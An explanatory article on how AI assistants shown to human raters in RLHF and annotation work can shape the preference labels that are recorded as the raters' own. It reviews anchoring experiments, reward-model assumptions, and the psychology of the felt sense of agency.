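# Misattributed authorship in AI-assisted human feedback

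## How human feedback is collected and where AI assistance enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people judge to be good. Developers pay people to compare the model's answers and use the comparisons to adjust the model. "Rater" here means anyone who does this work, including annotators, labellers and reviewers. Raters increasingly work with a second AI system that looks things up, criticises an answer or suggests which one to pick. "Assistant" here means that second system, and not the model whose answers the rater is judging.

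When a rater judges with an AI assistant's help, the dataset normally records the judgement as the rater's own. But the assistant may have decided it, and the rater may be unable to tell. Misattributed authorship means that such a judgement is credited to the wrong source, either by the rater or in the dataset.

Developers still use human comparisons to train leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve its models, and Google (2026) lists human-preference data in its July summary of Gemini's training data. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is not public how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from AI.

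### From a choice to a trained model

An RLHF run starts with a prompt and two responses to it, usually from the model in training or a closely related one. A rater reads both and says which is better. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The form often offers a scale, such as five points from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early work at Anthropic used eight points and allowed no ties. For training, developers commonly reduce the rating to a single bit that records which response won, called a preference label. Lambert points out that the winner is only the better of the two responses, and both may be wrong.

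The developer next trains a reward model, typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of text. Training adjusts it until the answers raters preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe set the pattern, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final reinforcement learning stage. No one rates answers in that final stage, so it relies on what the reward model learned from the raters' earlier choices. Recipes in 2026 have many more stages, and some methods, such as Direct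 Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same labels.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, a rater should pick A 50 per cent of the time. If A's reward is one point higher, that rises to about 73 per cent, and at two points to about 88 per cent. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both rewards changes nothing. To fit the reward model, the developer minimises −log σ(r_winner − r_loser), averaged over all the labels. Each label widens the gap between the winner's reward and the loser's, with a stronger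 effect when the current rewards made that result less likely.

The formula contains only the two rewards, with no term for the person who chose or what was on that person's screen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference in rewards matters, and choices are independent across pairs, with "no annotator effects". The guide acknowledges that practice often violates these. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls the Bradley–Terry model "deliberately minimal" and notes that the labels may come from annotators, experts, AI feedback or automatic checkers. The arithmetic is the same for every source, so a label that a rater copied from an assistant pushes the same two scores apart by as much as one the rater reached after long thought.

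*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats a preference label as a record of a comparison made under particular conditions, and warns that conditions shared by many raters can correlate their answers. When that happens, a thousand labels hold less information than a thousand independent opinions would. An assistant that gives every rater the same advice seems to be one such condition.

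According to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, developers also assume that the rater holds a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling many raters recovers the true signal. They accept that this works tolerably well when one response is plainly better. On questions of value, however, people often form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient, or answer without having an opinion. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. So raters often have no firm judgement when an AI assistant begins helping them.

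### What the assistant puts on the screen

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to give up a secure job and move closer to an ageing father. In answer A, the chatbot lists what the user would gain and lose and asks which of these matters most. In answer B, it suggests three months of unpaid leave as a trial before any resignation. A rater has to choose the better answer. On the rater's screen, a panel from an AI assistant recommends B because it gives the user a concrete next step. The rater picks B, and the dataset records the prompt, the two answers and B as the winner. This is an assisted label. The unassisted judgement is the one the rater would have given with the panel switched off, and it can't be recovered from that record.

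The panel is there because some tasks are too hard for people to judge alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers with web access checked single sentences from Google's Gemini for factual accuracy and got only 75.1 per cent right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. An expert lawyer would need so long to check one that even a single label would be prohibitively expensive. If a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly judge whether the flaw is real.

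Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided, usually by giving them AI help. Google DeepMind prefers the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean just covering many cases. Shah and colleagues want amplified oversight to produce feedback as good as a human could give if they understood all the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect on it.

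Collecting good human data is also expensive. Lambert puts the cost at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and considers a contract of about $500,000 small. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a paper on language models in annotation work, identifies cost and consistency as the main difficulties with human labelling. Having an AI assistant do part of the reading, the same way each time, is an obvious thing to try for both problems.

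Forms of AI assistance differ in how much of the decision they leave to the rater. The list below runs roughly from least to most leading.

| Form of assistance | What the rater of A and B might see | What the rater still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Links and snippets about unpaid leave and caring for a parent | Find what is relevant, weigh it, choose |
| Selected evidence | Quotations the assistant has picked out, such as the rules on carers' leave | Weigh them, choose |
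| Critique | "Answer A never tells the user what to do" | Check the objection, look for faults it missed, choose |
| Opposing arguments | A case for A beside a case for B | Decide which case is stronger |
| Recommended verdict | "B is better: it gives the user a concrete next step" | Agree or disagree |
| Pre-filled answer | A form with B already ticked | Submit it, or notice a reason to change it |

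Jain and colleagues built several of these from one fact-checking assistant by hiding parts of its output. Some raters saw only search queries and results. Others also saw word-for-word quotations from web pages, or the assistant's reasoning, its verdict, or a confidence score such as "low (65%)". A debate version showed two complete arguments for opposite verdicts side by side. The researchers describe search results and quotations as "less leading", and their accuracy measurements support the distinction. Shah and colleagues warn about the most leading kind of assistance, where a rater is "spoon-fed" with a persuasive explanation and might then always defer to the assistant.

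The order is not strict, since a critique of A alone may well push a rater harder than a pair of opposing arguments. An assistant can also lead a rater without mentioning a verdict. The annotation platform in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) shows raters the user's query, the candidate responses, some retrieved notes, and an analysis of what the user wanted, written by the policy model (the model in training). The platform's developers sensibly wanted judgements to rest on "accurate information rather than annotator intuition", but raters then judge the model's answers against the model's own reading of the question. If such an analysis described the user with the ageing father as wanting a decision, B would start with a large advantage.

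Developers can also leave the human rater out. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), a language model compares two segments of traffic data against written objectives and outputs 1 or 2 for the better segment, or 0 if it is not confident. The pipeline discards the zeros and trains on the rest. Anthropic's Constitutional AI likewise uses feedback from an AI, based on a written list of principles. Whatever their quality, these labels are not presented as a person's, and anyone who uses the data can take that into account. An AI-assisted label is presented as a person's judgment, but someone reading the dataset cannot tell whether the rater studied both answers or glanced at the panel and clicked.

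### Three senses of authorship

The question of who chose B can mean three things. One is causal authorship, which concerns whose input the judgement depended on. The choice of B depended on the assistant if the rater would have chosen differently had the panel recommended A or been switched off. Often the choice will depend on both the rater and the assistant. A single label cannot show whether it depended on the assistant, because nobody can observe the same rater seeing the same pair for the first time both with and without the panel.

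Felt authorship belongs to whoever the rater experiences, or later remembers, as having made the judgement, and recorded authorship to whoever the dataset lists. Misattributed authorship occurs when either of these differs from causal authorship.

Without the assistant, the rater might have preferred A for its questions. If the panel draws attention to B's practical step, the rater might pick B and, by the end of the shift, remember having liked that step from the start. Causal and felt authorship would then differ, because the label depended on the assistant but would feel like the rater's own. A rater can also make the opposite error and feel steered towards B when they would have chosen it anyway.

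In peer review, causal and recorded authorship can differ. Pangram, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, ran its detector on the reviews that human reviewers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. The detector classed 15,899 of them, or 21 per cent, as fully AI-generated. In a control run on reviews from 2022, it never confused fully human text with fully AI-generated text, so false positives are unlikely to explain the figure. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and holds them responsible for what it produces. If a reviewer doesn't disclose that a model wrote a review, the model's judgement is recorded as the reviewer's own.

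Felt and recorded authorship can also differ when people know where the words came from. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports two experiments, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people did not consider themselves the owners or authors of text that an AI had written for them, but refrained from publicly declaring the AI as author. Their sense of ownership rose with their influence over the text. The studies concern writing, not rating, but a rater could similarly know that the panel decided and still submit B because the form has no box for reporting the panel's role.

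Who made a judgement is a separate question from whether the label is right. If an assistant correctly marks a sentence as false and the rater simply agrees, the label is accurate but the judgement is the assistant's. If a tired rater misreads answer A and picks B unaided, the judgement is poor but entirely the rater's own. Whether authorship matters in addition to accuracy depends on what the developer wanted raters for, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three possible roles. Under "extension", raters apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time for, so the designers lose nothing by relying on an assistant that predicts those views better than the raters do. Under "evidence", raters help to establish some fact, so accuracy is what matters. However, ten raters who follow one assistant no longer provide ten independent judgements, and if the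 fact in question is what the public prefers, a copied verdict is evidence about the assistant. Under "authority", raters represent the wider population and have some right to decide how the system behaves. Their choices count because of who they are, so an assistant's verdict does not have the same standing, even if it is wise.

The question about the job and the father has no answer key. Jain and colleagues say that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI about human preferences, which seems right but incomplete. An assistant might correctly predict that this rater would prefer B after an afternoon's thought. A label based on that prediction would match the rater's considered preference, and might even meet the standard of unlimited reflection that Shah and colleagues set for oversight, although the rater would have done none of the reflecting.

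## How AI suggestions change the labels people give

Suppose the rater has read both answers about the job and the ageing father, leans slightly towards A, and then sees the panel recommend B. The rater could end up choosing B for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

Anchoring is the influence of a value or answer seen first on the judgement that follows. The oldest explanation for it is insufficient adjustment. If the panel had scored B at 8 out of 10, a rater who found 8 too generous might work down from it and stop at 7, the first score that seemed acceptable. Without seeing the panel's score, the same rater might have given 5. This explanation fits scores better than choices between A and B, which have no midpoint to stop at, though choices made on a graded scale leave some room for it.

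A suggestion can also influence which reasons a rater looks for. After reading that B gives the user a concrete next step, the rater rereads the answers looking for next steps, finds one only in B, and now has a sincere reason to pick B. The rater pays less attention to the questions in answer A, although nobody has argued against them.

The rater may also defer to the assistant, treating the panel's verdict as evidence. This is reasonable if the assistant is usually right and the rater is unsure. When people rely too much on a machine's suggestions, psychologists call it automation bias. Finally, agreeing may be less work. It takes one click, while disagreeing can mean rereading both answers or typing a justification, so a tired rater might accept B without having any opinion of the assistant.

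If each route worked alone, it should leave different traces:

| Route | Time spent | Hard items | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Raters who take longer should move further from the suggestion | More influence, because many answers seem acceptable | Should help if they keep the rater adjusting |
| Selective search for reasons | Little or no saving, since the rater is still reading | More influence where the text supports several readings | Naming the source should do little; asking for reasons against the suggestion should help |
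| Deference | Faster, mainly where the rater is unsure | More influence where the assistant seems to know better | Naming the source, or showing its errors, should change how often raters follow it |
| Saving effort | Faster, especially on accepted suggestions | More influence, because checking costs most | Should do little unless disagreeing also becomes cheaper |

All four predict more influence on hard items, so finding it there says little about the cause. Time and warnings separate them better.

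### What the anchoring experiments support

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10, and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying for accuracy did not reduce the effect. People also anchor on their own partial calculations. High school students had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, which equals 40,320. Their median answer was 512. The median was 2,250 among students who saw the same numbers in descending order, where the first few steps give larger results.

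*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a later meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, confirms the effect. Answers given after high and low anchors differed by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, a large gap that stayed large after corrections for publication bias. The effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, like the wheel's. Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, link inflated estimates of anchoring to studies too small to measure it well.

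An AI assistant's suggestion is on topic and usually informative, so it should influence raters more than a random number would, and it deserves some weight. Any movement towards the wheel's number was an error, because the wheel had no information about the United Nations. But GPT-4 may well have information about the right label, so a rater who moves towards its suggestion may be correcting a mistake. Most of the disagreement about assisted labelling is about whether raters who move towards a suggestion are making an error or correcting one.

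Warning people about anchoring seems to do little to weaken it. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two replications of earlier findings on what weakens anchoring. The first, from 2021, found evidence that forewarning people does not change how far they adjust from anchors they generate themselves. The second, from 2024, again found robust anchoring, and forewarning did not change its strength. Across published studies, anchoring is weaker when people are rewarded for accuracy, but a preregistered study of 1,968 people in the preprint *50 Years of Anchoring* found no such difference. Knowledge of the subject and deliberate debiasing did matter.

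The anchoring effect is better supported than its best-known explanation, the adjustment account, which holds that people start at the anchor, move towards their answer and stop too early. That account is in some doubt because *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* tested it strictly and found no evidence that people move from the anchor in a single direction.

### Correcting a parser's output

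Researchers who label text faced this problem long before language models. In 1993 the Penn Treebank project, a large collection of grammatically labelled English, compared people who tagged words from scratch with people who corrected a program's tags. Those who corrected tags worked faster and agreed with each other more often, 96.5 per cent of the time compared with 92.8 per cent. The project also judged their labels to be better. Projects in German, French and Arabic adopted the same method, now called pre-annotation.

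Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, suspected that some of this agreement came from the program. They recruited five MIT students who had two months of training and then several months of practice at marking each word's part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between the two. For each of 360 sentences from English learners' essays, one student annotated the sentence from scratch and a second reviewed the result. A third student corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The reviewers did not know whether the annotations came from a person or a program, and the form required them to act on every line, so they could not approve a sentence by leaving it untouched.

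This gave three sets of reference labels for the same sentences. Against the human set, both parsers got about 82 per cent of words fully right. Against labels that students had made by correcting Turbo's output, Turbo scored 89 per cent and RBG 85. Against the labels based on RBG's output, RBG scored 88 and Turbo 84. Both parsers scored higher on either corrected set than on the human set, and each outscored the other on the set based on its own output. Someone choosing between them on corrected labels would therefore have picked whichever one had done the pre-annotation.

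The fifth student then ranked the labels wherever the sets differed, without knowing which set each label came from. These judges preferred the human labels to the Turbo-based ones in 62 to 64 per cent of cases, and to the RBG-based ones in 57 to 61 per cent. Most of the loss in quality came from answers that only one parser had given. When a reviewer had approved one of those, the judges preferred the human alternative 74 to 85 per cent of the time. When both parsers had given the same answer, they preferred the human alternative 52 to 58 per cent of the time.

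In this experiment, the suggestions made trained people's labels worse. The students did not know that a program had produced the suggestions, so faith in AI can't easily explain the result. They may have trusted the suggestions because they had spent months reviewing one another's work.

### Reviewing GPT-4's suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used a task with no answer key and little agreement among people, unlike grammar, which has guidelines and usually a correct answer. The main experiment used 200 quotes from small-group conversations about COVID-19 and vaccines, held in New York in 2022. Community workers had written 20 labels for what speakers mentioned, such as mistrust of the vaccine or employers' influence on health decisions, and raters ticked every label that applied. Including a smaller replication on conversations from Boston, the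 study used 410 crowdworkers and produced over 7,000 annotations.

Five raters labelled each quote in each condition, and no rater took part in more than one condition. The control group saw only the quote and the form. A second group also saw GPT-4's labels in a list headed "Suggested tags". A third group saw the same list under a heading that identified the tags as AI-generated, and a fourth saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the form. The researchers repeated the "Suggested tags" condition with labels from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

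They then took the labels that the model had suggested for each quote and worked out what share the raters had given as well:

| Raters out of five who had to give the label | No suggestions shown (GPT-4's labels) | GPT-4's suggestions shown | Llama's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

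The ranges cover the three ways of presenting GPT-4's labels, so disclosing the source changed the majority figure by at most six percentage points. The share of suggestions that all five raters endorsed was highest with highlighting, at 38 per cent.

Projects usually collect five opinions and take the majority so that individual mistakes cancel out. This works when raters make mistakes separately, but a majority vote magnifies an influence they all share. Suppose five raters decide independently and each has a 45 per cent chance of ticking a label. The label then gets a majority 41 per cent of the time. If a suggestion raises each rater's chance by 25 points, to 70 per cent, the label gets a majority 84 per cent of the time, an increase of 43 points.

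The researchers next asked how good GPT-4 would look if someone tested it against these labels. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the reference labels confirm, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

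Suppose unassisted raters give a label to 20 quotes and GPT-4 gives it to 30, with 15 quotes in common. Measured against the raters' labels, GPT-4's precision is 15/30, its recall is 15/20, and its F1 is 0.60. If the raters instead see GPT-4's labels and accept 10 of the 15 they would otherwise have left out, the reference set grows to 30 quotes, of which GPT-4 labeled 25. Its F1 rises to 0.83 even though its output hasn't changed.

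In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 against unassisted labels to 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen its suggestions in a plain list. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82 for the label about trust in community organisations, but stayed at 0.81 for the label about life after the pandemic, presumably because raters already applied that label much as the model did.

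AI suggestions could also change a study's findings. People labeling without assistance marked only 4 quotes as mentioning data as a basis for vaccine decisions, making it the rarest of three personal motives. People labeling with GPT-4's assistance marked 19, which tied that motive for second place. A health department that read the assisted version would get a noticeably different idea of how its residents had made their decisions.

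Assisted raters in the New York experiment reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task and the community. They also did no worse on check questions, which about 12 per cent of raters failed overall. Schroeder and colleagues take this as basic assurance that raters still understood the task. The assurance is fairly weak because the team picked check questions on which nearly everyone agreed, and a rater could pass those while skimming the ambiguous quotes.

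Raters were not faster with GPT-4's suggestions either. They averaged 66 to 79 seconds per quote, against 54 in the control group, but they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. That question would need to take more than about 12 seconds for highlighted labels to have saved any time, and more than about 24 seconds for the lists to have done so. A small saving from highlighting is therefore possible, but one from the lists seems unlikely.

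### Improvement or echo

GPT-4 may have been right about many of those quotes. The unassisted raters often disagreed with each other, so its F1 of 0.47 against their majority could be low because of their mistakes as much as the model's. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives this some support. In the coding tasks it examines, agreement between language models and human coders closely tracks agreement among the coders themselves, while crowdworkers agree with the coders less. If that holds for the New York quotes, crowdworkers who moved towards GPT-4 were moving towards what careful coders would say. Assistants also catch things that people miss. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which classifies speakers from what they say, a model identified an Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian" as a sign of a vegetarian speaker, which human raters had missed. Because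 of the risk of anchoring, raters in that project see the model's labels only after making a first judgement.

GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the unassisted raters. Two models can make the same mistake, but in the parser experiment, the answers that both programs gave were the most reliable.

On the other hand, raters who saw GPT-4's labels ended up close to GPT-4, and raters who saw Llama's ended up equally close to Llama. Copying would produce this result, but so could labels midway between the two models, since they would also score well against both. Ruling that out would require comparing the two assisted groups directly. The experiment used the unassisted crowd's labels as its ground truth. The community workers' labels would have made a better test, because the workers wrote the codebook and had themselves labelled quotes from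 the conversations, so their labels come closest to what the categories were supposed to mean.

Some of the control group may have used language models too. An earlier study found that up to 46 per cent of crowdworkers on a summarising task had done so on their own initiative, and the *Observational Equivalence* study disabled copying and pasting to discourage it. Any hidden use in New York would have made the control labels more like a model's, so the true effect of the suggestions would be larger than the measured one.

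Crowdworkers may also be unusually easy to sway. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) instead studied professional translators, all native German speakers, who marked errors in English-to-German translations and then scored each passage from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, a tool built on GPT-4 had already marked likely errors but did not suggest scores.

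The assisted translators submitted 1.63 errors per passage, against 0.45 without help. The tool alone marked 1.51. Average scores dropped from 81.8 to 76.7. The correlation between two translators' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53, and the correlation between a translator's scores and their own scores two months later rose from 0.22 to 0.49. Automation bias may explain the steadier scores, although Zouhar and colleagues argue that it can't, because the translators assigned every score themselves. The highlighted errors lowered the scores by five points even though nobody proposed a number, and two people who start from the same highlights will tend to give similar scores. This looks like the selective search for reasons, with the highlights affecting which reasons come to mind first.

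Yet the translators still caught errors that the tool had missed. The researchers planted nonsense in some passages and made sure that the tool left it unmarked. Assisted translators marked 71 per cent of these errors, compared with 56 per cent for unassisted translators. They did less well at scoring, giving the damaged version a lower score than the original 76 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent without help. But their scores for individual passages correlated better with an earlier set of expert annotations than unassisted translators' scores did. On balance, the assistance probably improved the labels here.

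Both the tool and the assisted translators ranked a GPT-4 translation first, which Zouhar and colleagues take as a sign that the method favours systems built on the same model as the assistant. They also advise against using AI-assisted labels to evaluate automatic metrics. In RLHF, a developer's assistant and the model it helps judge may well be closely related.

Some raters rework nearly everything they receive. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), annotators for FrameNet, a project that catalogues the kinds of situation that words evoke, accepted only 6.61 per cent of the machine's annotations unchanged and rejected 19.68 per cent. They produced more annotations, and more varied ones, than people working without the machine, which is the clearest evidence that suggestions don't always make labels more uniform. Even so, about 65 per cent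 of the final annotations began as machine output that someone had partly kept, and the parser study suggests that a starting point can still influence labels after people correct it. In an experiment described in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), people edited a model's suggested relevance labels for search results, with no obvious gain over leaving the job to the model.

### What moves the rater

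Showing that a rater was wrong to follow a suggestion requires knowing the correct answer, as Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) did in *Bias in the Loop*. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they could decide which were wrong and how. Everyone saw ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven had wrong figures and three had right ones.

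Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the other half only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to type rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, as one would expect of people saving effort. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66, though this difference disappeared in a regression with controls.

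Assistance doesn't reliably speed people up, as it should if saving effort were the main way suggestions change labels. The New York raters saved no measurable time, the FrameNet annotators saved little, and the translators took 52 seconds per passage, down from 58. But in *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), raters looking for moral themes in posts about vaccination reported that labels with explanations cut their time by at least half. The saving probably depends on how much reading a suggestion lets the rater skip. The crowdworkers checking emissions spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds).

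The evidence for deference is better, though indirect. A week before the task, some participants had answered questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The people who had skipped the survey, more than half the sample, behaved much like those who favoured AI. This is a correlation, and people who trust AI may differ from sceptics in other ways. But it fits the New York result on disclosure, if raters there assumed that any suggested tag came from a competent source.

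The evidence that people defer less to a source after seeing it fail is mixed. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest, and found no effect on how participants responded to the next seven. The translators, however, accepted 84 per cent of the tool's marks in the document just before a planted error and 73 per cent in the one just after. The difference may be due to how visible the failures were. A sentence that suddenly turns into nonsense about squirrels is hard to miss, whereas a participant who overlooked a wrong emissions figure had no reason to think less of the AI.

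A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not help either, which agrees with the wheel-of-fortune result from 1974. The participants may already have been trying hard. They caught 82 per cent of suggestions with a mistyped digit and about 77 per cent of those that took a real figure from the wrong cell, but 31 per cent of those where spotting the error required understanding the rules for counting emissions.

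On one of the hardest tables in the experiment, only 21 per cent of participants accepted the AI's suggested figure, even though it was correct. Seeing why it was correct required knowing about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. This result is evidence against the idea that people defer most on hard items. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment also can't show how they would have done without them, and they may have failed on the hard tables because of the difficulty rather than the suggestions.

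None of these experiments gave raters two chatbot answers and recommended one of them, the situation that matters most for preference labels. The nearest evidence is about prices. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* examines how much people say they would pay for things, where no answer is correct, and finds that anchors generally work across procedures and groups of participants. If many such preferences form on the spot, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, a panel showing "B is better" is a very prominent cue. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters comparing responses do not notice when someone swaps their recorded preference, which also suggests that many of these preferences are loosely held. A recommendation probably influences a rater choosing between A and B at least as strongly as it did with the New York quotes, and the rater has nothing like the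 table of emissions to check the answer against.

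## Why an assisted judgement can feel like one's own

A rater whom the panel has swayed towards B may believe that the choice was theirs alone. Psychologists call the feeling behind this belief the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) write in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* that this sense normally lets people distinguish events they caused from those caused by chance or by someone else.

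An influential theory in psychology holds that people can't watch their own decisions form, and that they infer from the circumstances whether a decision was theirs, much as they would infer who had knocked over a vase. If they could watch the process, they would rarely mistake an assisted judgement for their own.

### The cues people go by

Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), introduce the theory with the example of a tree branch. Someone looks at the branch on a windless day, thinks it is about to move, and sees it move. Then this happens again. Most people would begin to feel, absurdly, that they were moving the branch. They would not feel this if the branch had moved before they had the thought, if something else had moved instead, or if they had seen a lumberjack move it.

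Wegner and Wheatley think people rely on inference even to tell that they moved their own arms. A person thinks of raising an arm, the arm goes up, and the person concludes that the thought caused the movement. Three cues support this conclusion: the thought comes shortly before the act (priority), it matches the act (consistency), and no other cause is apparent (exclusivity).

The feeling of having chosen an act may often be accurate, but it can persist when something else has influenced the act. Wegner and Wheatley cite an experiment by Brasil-Neto and colleagues, who magnetically stimulated the motor area of the brain while people chose whether to move their left or right index finger. People markedly favoured the finger on the side opposite the stimulation, especially when they responded quickly, but still felt that they were choosing. Wegner and Wheatley caution that the researchers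 did not describe in detail how they assessed this feeling.

A panel that recommends B satisfies priority and consistency almost perfectly. The rater reads "B is better", thinks of B and clicks on B. Priority requires only that a matching thought come before the act, whatever its source. Wegner and Wheatley guess that the thought must come within about 3 seconds of the act, or perhaps 30, for the act to feel willed. Raters labelling the New York quotes took about a minute over each, so the thought prompted by the panel could fade before the click. But the rater will usually think "B" again while moving the cursor, and this second thought has no obvious source except the rater's own mind.

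Exclusivity works against the feeling of having decided, because the panel is an obvious rival cause and people tend to give one cause less credit when they can see another. How much less probably depends on what else the rater can point to. Raters who clicked within seconds have little thinking of their own to recall, but those who have just reread both answers can recall plenty, and may regard the panel as a second opinion that happened to agree.

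Repetition could matter too. Wegner and Wheatley suggest that people under hypnosis lose the feeling of control because a suggestion precedes every act, until their own thoughts seem only to repeat what the hypnotist said. A rater on the three-hundredth panel of the day might feel the same way, or might no longer notice the panel. The theory is compatible with both, so it can't by itself predict whether assisted raters will overestimate or underestimate their own part in a decision.

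### The I Spy experiment

To test the priority cue, Wegner and Wheatley built something like a Ouija board. Each of 51 students sat opposite a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. Both rested their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and together moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 toys. Every 30 seconds or so, music signalled them to stop. They then separately rated the stop on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop". The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

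The students also heard words through headphones, such as "swan". Their partner heard instructions, but the students believed the partner was hearing different words. On four trials, the partner steered the cursor to a particular toy and forced a stop there. The student heard the name of that toy 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. On the other trials, the partner let the student stop anywhere.

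Students rated the forced stops as 52 per cent intended on average, and the free stops as 56 per cent. They rated forced stops higher when they had heard the toy's name 1 or 5 seconds beforehand than when they had heard it much earlier or just afterwards. Hearing a name did not make students steer towards the toy on free stops. The cursor ended up an average of 7.6 centimetres from a toy whose name they had heard, and 7.8 centimetres from the same toy when they had heard the name of something not in the picture.

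This is thin evidence for such a well-known result. The partner often failed to force the stop in time, so the researchers had usable ratings from only 27 to 40 students at each of the four timings, and from just eight students at all four. The timing effect narrowly passed the conventional threshold for statistical significance. It needs to be tested in a larger sample with fewer lost trials before anyone relies on it. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, a 2018 review, finds "some support" for the theory in a few studies, including I Spy.

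A later experiment from Wegner's group, known as "helping hands", supports the same conclusion. Participants looked in a mirror at another person's arms, positioned to look like their own. They reported more control over the arms' movements when they had just heard a matching instruction.

### Objections from Nahmias and Reimer

In *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, the philosopher Eddy Nahmias (2005) objects that these effects are small. The best-timed words in I Spy raised ratings from about 45 to about 60. In the helping hands experiment, the matching instruction added about one point on a seven-point scale, and the average stayed below three. Participants felt slightly more in control, but they did not believe that they had moved someone else's arms.

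Nahmias also doubts that the three cues are enough to produce a normal sense of agency, or that people always need them. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a patient, Christina, who had lost the bodily sense of where her limbs were. She learned to move by watching herself, so her intentions came before her movements, matched them and were their only apparent cause, but she still felt disembodied. A practised guitarist, by contrast, plays without a separate thought before each note and still feels like the one playing.

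Wegner's larger claim is that conscious will is an illusion, and Nahmias thinks the experiments can't establish it. A hologram can make someone see an orange that isn't there, but that doesn't show that oranges never cause people to see oranges. Likewise, people sometimes misjudge what caused an act, but that doesn't show that intentions never cause acts. This objection seems right, but the question about raters requires only that people can be wrong about who decided, which Nahmias accepts.

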